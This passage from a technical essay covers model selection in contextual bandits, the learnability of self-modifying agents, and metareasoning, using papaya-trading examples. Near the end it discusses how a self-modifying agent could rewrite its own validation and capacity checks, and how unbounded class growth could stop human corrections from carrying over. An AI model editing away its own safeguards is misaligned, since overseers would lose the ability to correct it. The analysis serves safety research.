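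This is the strongest case for the free-disposal view. By setting aside some examples for validation, the agent can use any amount of computation with little risk of doing much worse than before. But validation needs so few examples only because each one tests every rule. After tasting one papaya, the agent can check what all 31 rules would have predicted about it.

### When an agent sees only the results of its own actions

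In each round of a contextual bandit problem, an agent sees some information, called the context, chooses an action, and learns the loss from that action only. A policy assigns an action to each context. The agent's regret is its total loss minus that of the best fixed policy in some class.

If the agent knows which policy class Π to use, the Exp4 algorithm keeps its regret to about sqrt(K·T·ln|Π|), where K is the number of actions and T the number of rounds. With three actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 455 for a thousand policies and 644 for a million.

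The agent may instead have a nested series of classes, each containing the one before, without knowing how large a class it needs. Foster, Krishnamurthy and Luo (2019), in *Model selection for contextual bandits*, introduced this problem. They wanted an agent whose regret depends on the smallest class that contains the best policy, as if it had known that class from the start. A year later, in *Open Problem* (2020), they offered $300 to anyone who could prove whether even a weaker guarantee is possible for policy classes in general. For some fixed α from ½ up to 1, the regret to every class Π in the series would be of order

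(ln|Π|)^(1−α) × T^α

Marinov and Zimmert (2021), in *The Pareto Frontier of model selection for general Contextual Bandits*, proved that it isn't.

### The trader and the advisers

In a rough version of Marinov and Zimmert's construction, a trader can sell a crate of papayas every day to a steady buyer, who pays 52.5% of the full price, or at one of two auctions. One auction pays the full price that day and the other pays nothing. A trillion advisers each recommend an auction. Either none of them has any skill, or exactly one does and is right 55% of the time.

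The small class contains only the policy of always selling to the steady buyer. The large class also contains the policies of following each adviser. If no adviser has skill, the steady buyer is best, and every day at the auctions costs the trader 2.5% of the full price on average. If one adviser has skill, every day with the steady buyer costs the trader 2.5% compared with following that adviser.

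The trader learns nothing about the advisers by selling to the steady buyer. After a day at either auction, the trader knows which auction paid and can score all trillion advisers at once. But many advisers will have excellent records by luck. After 138 days at the auctions, the luckiest adviser will have been right about 110 times, while a skilled one can expect to be right only 76 times.

Looking for the best adviser would clearly take longer than that. Marinov and Zimmert's main technical result is that finding out whether any skilled adviser exists takes about as long as identifying that adviser. Whatever test the trader applies to the 138 days, there is some skilled adviser for whom a positive result is at most 1.7 percentage points more likely than if nobody had skill.

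The trader therefore has to accept a tradeoff. Suppose the regret to the small class is never more than about C·√T. Then in some case the regret to the large class Π is at least of order

max(C, ln|Π|/C) × √T

With a million rounds and ln|Π| = 100, and ignoring constants, this gives:

| Largest regret to the small class | Regret to the large class that the agent can't rule out |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100,000 |
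| 2,000 | 50,000 |
| 5,000 | 20,000 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 |

An agent that knew it needed the large class could keep its regret to about 10,000, and one that knew the small class was enough would follow that class's only policy and have no regret. An agent that knows neither can match the 10,000 only by accepting a possible regret of 10,000 to the small class as well. No agent can do much better than this, and Marinov and Zimmert also give an algorithm that achieves every tradeoff of this kind up to logarithmic factors.

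Free disposal still protects an agent that cares only about the small class, since the trader can ignore the advisers. But the agent can't find out whether ignoring them is a mistake without risking much more regret. Not knowing the right class can multiply the regret here by ten or more, whereas choosing between two classes with labelled examples raised the guaranteed error by at most 0.003.

### How general is the price?

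The exact tradeoff for a fixed environment covers only "proper" algorithms, such as Exp4, which pick a policy from the list before looking at the day's context. For other algorithms, Marinov and Zimmert prove the weaker result that none can satisfy the requirements of the open problem.

They also prove nearly the same tradeoff for every algorithm when an adversary can react to the agent. Once the agent has tried the alternatives often enough to find the best action, the adversary changes which action is best, so the agent loses reward while exploring and never gets to use what it learned. This works even if the agent knows when each change happens.

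Later work has built on these limits. *A second order regret bound for NormalHedge* (2026) restates the lower bound and links it to whether one algorithm can compete with the best half, or the best tenth, of a set of policies. *Best-of-Both-Worlds Algorithms for Linear Contextual Bandits* (2023) reports a 2022 result that perfect selection is impossible even among learners whose regret grows only logarithmically. Agents that don't explore have a similar problem. In *Model Selection in Batch Policy Optimization* (2021), an agent chooses between two actions using a fixed record of past decisions. It would have little regret if it were told which of two nested classes to trust, but the paper proves a lower bound on the regret of any algorithm that has only the data.

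All these results are for the worst case. Foster and colleagues had already found a more favourable case, in which losses depend linearly on features of the context and the features vary enough. In that case, an agent can estimate how much a larger class would help before it can learn the parameters of either class. The trader can't do this, because detecting that a skilled adviser exists is as hard as identifying which adviser it is.

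*Optimal Model Selection in Contextual Bandits with Many Classes via Offline Oracles* (Krishnamurthy and Athey, 2021) gives broader conditions under which the agent loses little by having to choose a class. One of the classes must contain the true model of the rewards, and either the number of rounds must be large enough or there must be no policy that makes a wrong class look right. The example of the trader with a steady buyer violates this last condition, because a trader who never goes to the auctions never sees evidence against the small class. The paper's algorithm is also not proper in Marinov and Zimmert's sense, so the exact tradeoff doesn't apply to it.

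Krishnamurthy and Athey's algorithm uses simple classes in early rounds and more complex ones as data accumulate. They prove that this improves the guarantee in those early rounds, even for an agent that knows the right class from the start. An agent may therefore do better by leaving computation unused at first, even when it knows it will need that computation later.

### Agents that rewrite their own learning methods

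So far, a designer has fixed the list of classes and the rule for choosing among them. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) considers agents that can change both. Such an agent can edit its learning algorithm, its hypothesis class, its architecture, the machine it runs on, and the rule that decides which edits to accept. It makes an edit only if it can prove that the edit immediately raises its utility. This requirement comes from Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical agent that rewrites any part of itself when it can prove that doing so is useful.

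The reachable family is the set of hypothesis classes the agent could adopt through some series of such edits. Wang and colleagues' main theorem is that self-modification preserves PAC learnability if and only if a single finite bound holds for the VC dimension of every reachable class. If that bound is K, the agent needs on the order of K/ε² examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Without a bound, the agent can reach classes that need more examples than any number fixed in advance.

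For example, suppose a rule uses only the size of a papaya and predicts "tasty" wherever some polynomial in the size is positive. A polynomial of degree k can change sign up to k times, so polynomials of degree up to k can label any k + 1 sizes in every possible way, but they cannot do this for any set of k + 2 sizes. The VC dimension is therefore k + 1. If the agent can always raise the degree by one, the VC dimension has no limit.

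Limiting the VC dimension of each class separately isn't quite enough. A class with only one rule has VC dimension zero, but if every possible rule forms its own reachable class, the agent can look at its data and adopt whichever rule fits them perfectly. Wang and colleagues avoid this by assuming that all the reachable classes lie within one fixed family of limited VC dimension. The amount of data the agent needs then depends on all the classes it could have reached, not only the one it ends up with.

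The theorem makes the anonymous commenter's argument precise for one kind of agent, but the need for data comes from the freedom to adopt larger classes, not from a faster machine. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent that moves to a different machine needs the same number of examples as before, up to constant factors, if each machine can simulate the other. The agent can simulate its old learning program and get the same output from the same data. This is essentially the free-disposal proof, and like PAC theory in general, it ignores how long the program takes.

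Moving to a much weaker machine can prevent learning. For example, rules of the form "x is greater than k", where k can be any whole number, have VC dimension one and are easy to learn. But a machine with a fixed memory of 1,000 states can end training in at most 1,000 states, so it can represent at most 1,000 of these rules. If the true threshold is far from all of the thresholds it can represent, and the examples lie in between, the machine fails however many examples it sees.

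### The two-gate rule

Wang and colleagues propose that an agent accept an edit only if it passes two tests:

- **Validation:** the error on held-out data must fall by at least 2ε + τ. Here ε allows for chance differences between validation error and true error, and τ is the smallest real improvement that counts.
- **Capacity:** the new class must lie within a fixed family whose VC dimension is at most K(m), a cap that depends on the number m of training examples.

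With high probability, every accepted edit then lowers the true error by at least τ, which also limits the number of edits. If the agent starts with an error of 40%, the best rule under the cap has an error of 10%, and τ is 2 percentage points, the agent can make at most 15 edits. Its final error is within about sqrt(K(m)/m) of the lowest error possible under the cap, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

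The suggested cap on VC dimension grows in proportion to √m, where m is the number of examples. With a cap of exactly √m, an agent with 10,000 examples could use classes of VC dimension up to 100, and one with a million examples could go up to 1,000. The error term would fall from 0.10 to about 0.03, even with the larger class. Under this cap, how much capacity to leave unused depends on the amount of data, not on the computation budget.

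The agent may invent new candidates after seeing how earlier ones did in validation, so it has to set ε cautiously, using a bound that covers every rule under the cap. For a cap of 31 and 95% confidence, reducing 2ε to 5 percentage points takes about 54,000 held-out examples if the constant in the formula is 1. That is almost ten times the 5,699 examples needed to compare 31 rules fixed before validation began.

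### What the experiments show

Wang and colleagues tested the two-gate rule by letting an agent raise the degree of a polynomial model up to 30. The agent had 150 training examples and 60 validation examples, and 35% of the labels were flipped at random. A "destructive" agent, which accepted every larger model class that didn't raise its training loss, ended with a test loss of 0.409. The agent using the two-gate rule stopped after a few edits with a test loss of 0.350, which is about as low as any rule could get with that many flipped labels.

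The validation test seems to have restrained the agent more than the cap did, since the cap of 31 was just high enough to allow a polynomial of degree 30 in one feature. The test had to be much looser than the theory suggests. With a constant of 1, an edit would have had to lower the validation error by 150 percentage points, so the agent could never have changed anything. The experiment used a constant of 0.10, which reduces the required improvement to about 15 points.

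In another experiment, Wang and colleagues kept the hypothesis class fixed and varied only how long the agent trained. They stopped one agent when the sum of its step sizes reached 2.5 and let the other run for 50,000 steps. The agent that stopped early had a smaller gap between test and training loss. But a small gap doesn't mean good predictions, since an agent that has barely trained does about equally badly on training and test data. These experiments support stopping early, which any trainer with held-out data can do, more than they support capping capacity.

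### Do the theorems apply to real agents?

Wang and colleagues also prove that self-modification can destroy learnability, but these theorems assume a utility function that directly rewards a higher VC dimension, which gives the agent a reason to enlarge its class. They reply that the main theorem doesn't need this reward, since any agent that is free to enlarge its class can pass the limit. That is true, but an agent rewarded only for fitting its sample has no reason to keep enlarging its class once the fit is perfect. Its class then stops growing, although it may already overfit badly.

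The guarantees are also worst-case, so losing them doesn't imply that the agent will learn badly on its actual task. Language models with seven parameters per token of text kept improving when trained with strong weight decay. Wang and colleagues argue that a single large model may generalize well, but that hundreds of edits accumulate more risk than a preference for simple solutions, such as the one weight decay creates, can offset. Their evidence is the polynomial experiment, which doesn't test large neural networks or hundreds of edits.

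They go further and write that no learning guarantee is possible without capacity bounds. Structural risk minimization is a counterexample. Polynomials of all degrees together have infinite VC dimension, but a learner that penalizes higher degrees still has a guarantee. As with Solomonoff's predictor, the guarantee depends on the target, here the polynomial's degree. Bandyopadhyay calls this weaker property nonuniform learnability. An agent can therefore replace the hard cap with a penalty, but then it can't know in advance how many examples will be enough.

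Capacity is also hard to measure. For ReLU networks, Wang and colleagues suggest a cap based on W·log W, where W is the number of weights. But Bartlett and colleagues showed that the VC dimension of these networks also grows with the number of layers. An agent could therefore raise its capacity without changing the measure by adding layers but no weights.

The rule also has to stay in place when the agent edits itself. Wang and colleagues study one kind of edit at a time, so the two tests stay fixed while the hypothesis class changes. A Gödel machine could rewrite the tests as well. If it could prove that removing the cap would immediately raise its utility, it would remove the cap. Someone could add a rule that protects the cap, but the agent could edit that rule too, unless there is some part of the system it cannot edit or its utility function gives it a reason to keep the cap. Even small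 changes can break the guarantee, because the proof requires the agent to choose the cap and the thresholds before it looks at the validation data.

*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) applies the theorem to human feedback and other safety measures, treating them as signals an agent has to learn from. If the agent enlarges its classes without limit, a finite number of corrections may no longer carry over to new situations. In 2015, the anonymous commenter hoped to use a similar effect, with an agent that would act more cautiously after an upgrade until it had more training.

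### The value of further computation

An agent also has to decide how long to think about each choice. Metareasoning, or reasoning about one's own reasoning, treats a computation as an action with a cost. The value of a computation is the expected improvement in the agent's choice minus that cost.

Suppose a trader can sell a crate locally for $10. Shipping it would be worth either $4 or $14, each equally likely, and a calculation would reveal which. Without the calculation, shipping is worth $9 on average, so the trader sells locally. With it, the trader ships only when shipping is worth $14, and makes $12 on average. The calculation is therefore worth doing if it costs less than $2. If shipping were worth either $4 or $9, the trader would sell locally whatever the result, so the calculation would be worth nothing even on a very fast computer.

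An agent that stops computing when no single further step is worth its cost can stop too early. Suppose a trader can ship goods or take an alternative worth $10. Shipping is worth $5 plus two unknown bonuses, each equally likely to be $0 or $3. Each bonus takes one calculation to reveal, at 10 cents per calculation. If the trader finds that one bonus is $3, the expected value of shipping rises only to $9.50, so a single calculation never changes the decision. But if both bonuses are $3, shipping is worth $11. This happens a quarter of the time, so being able to do both calculations improves the choice by 25 cents on average. The trader needs the second calculation only if the first finds a bonus, so the expected cost is 15 cents. A trader who follows the stopping rule does neither calculation and gives up an expected net gain of 10 cents.

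An agent could avoid this by considering whole sequences of computations. But ten possible computations give 100,000 sequences of five, even before the agent considers their possible results. Choosing among these sequences also takes computation, so the agent would have to decide how much to use for that choice, then how much to use for that decision, and in principle so on without end.

In practice, the agent with 31 candidate classes can follow a fixed rule instead of working out which one to train. It trains all 31 and uses validation to choose among them. If each class takes twice as long to train as the one before, training all 31 takes less than twice as long as training the largest. This isn't the best possible use of the computer, but it limits the loss to a factor of two in the agent's budget.

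An agent can also learn when to stop from experience. It could rerun its past decisions under 1,000 different stopping rules and keep the one that would have done best. If it scores each decision from 0 to 1, about 8,500 past decisions are enough to come within 0.05 of the best rule with 95% confidence, provided future decisions resemble them. The agent can repeat an old calculation and stop it at a different point, but it must also know how the resulting action would have turned out. If it saw only the result of the action it took, it lacks the data to score rules that would have led to a different action.
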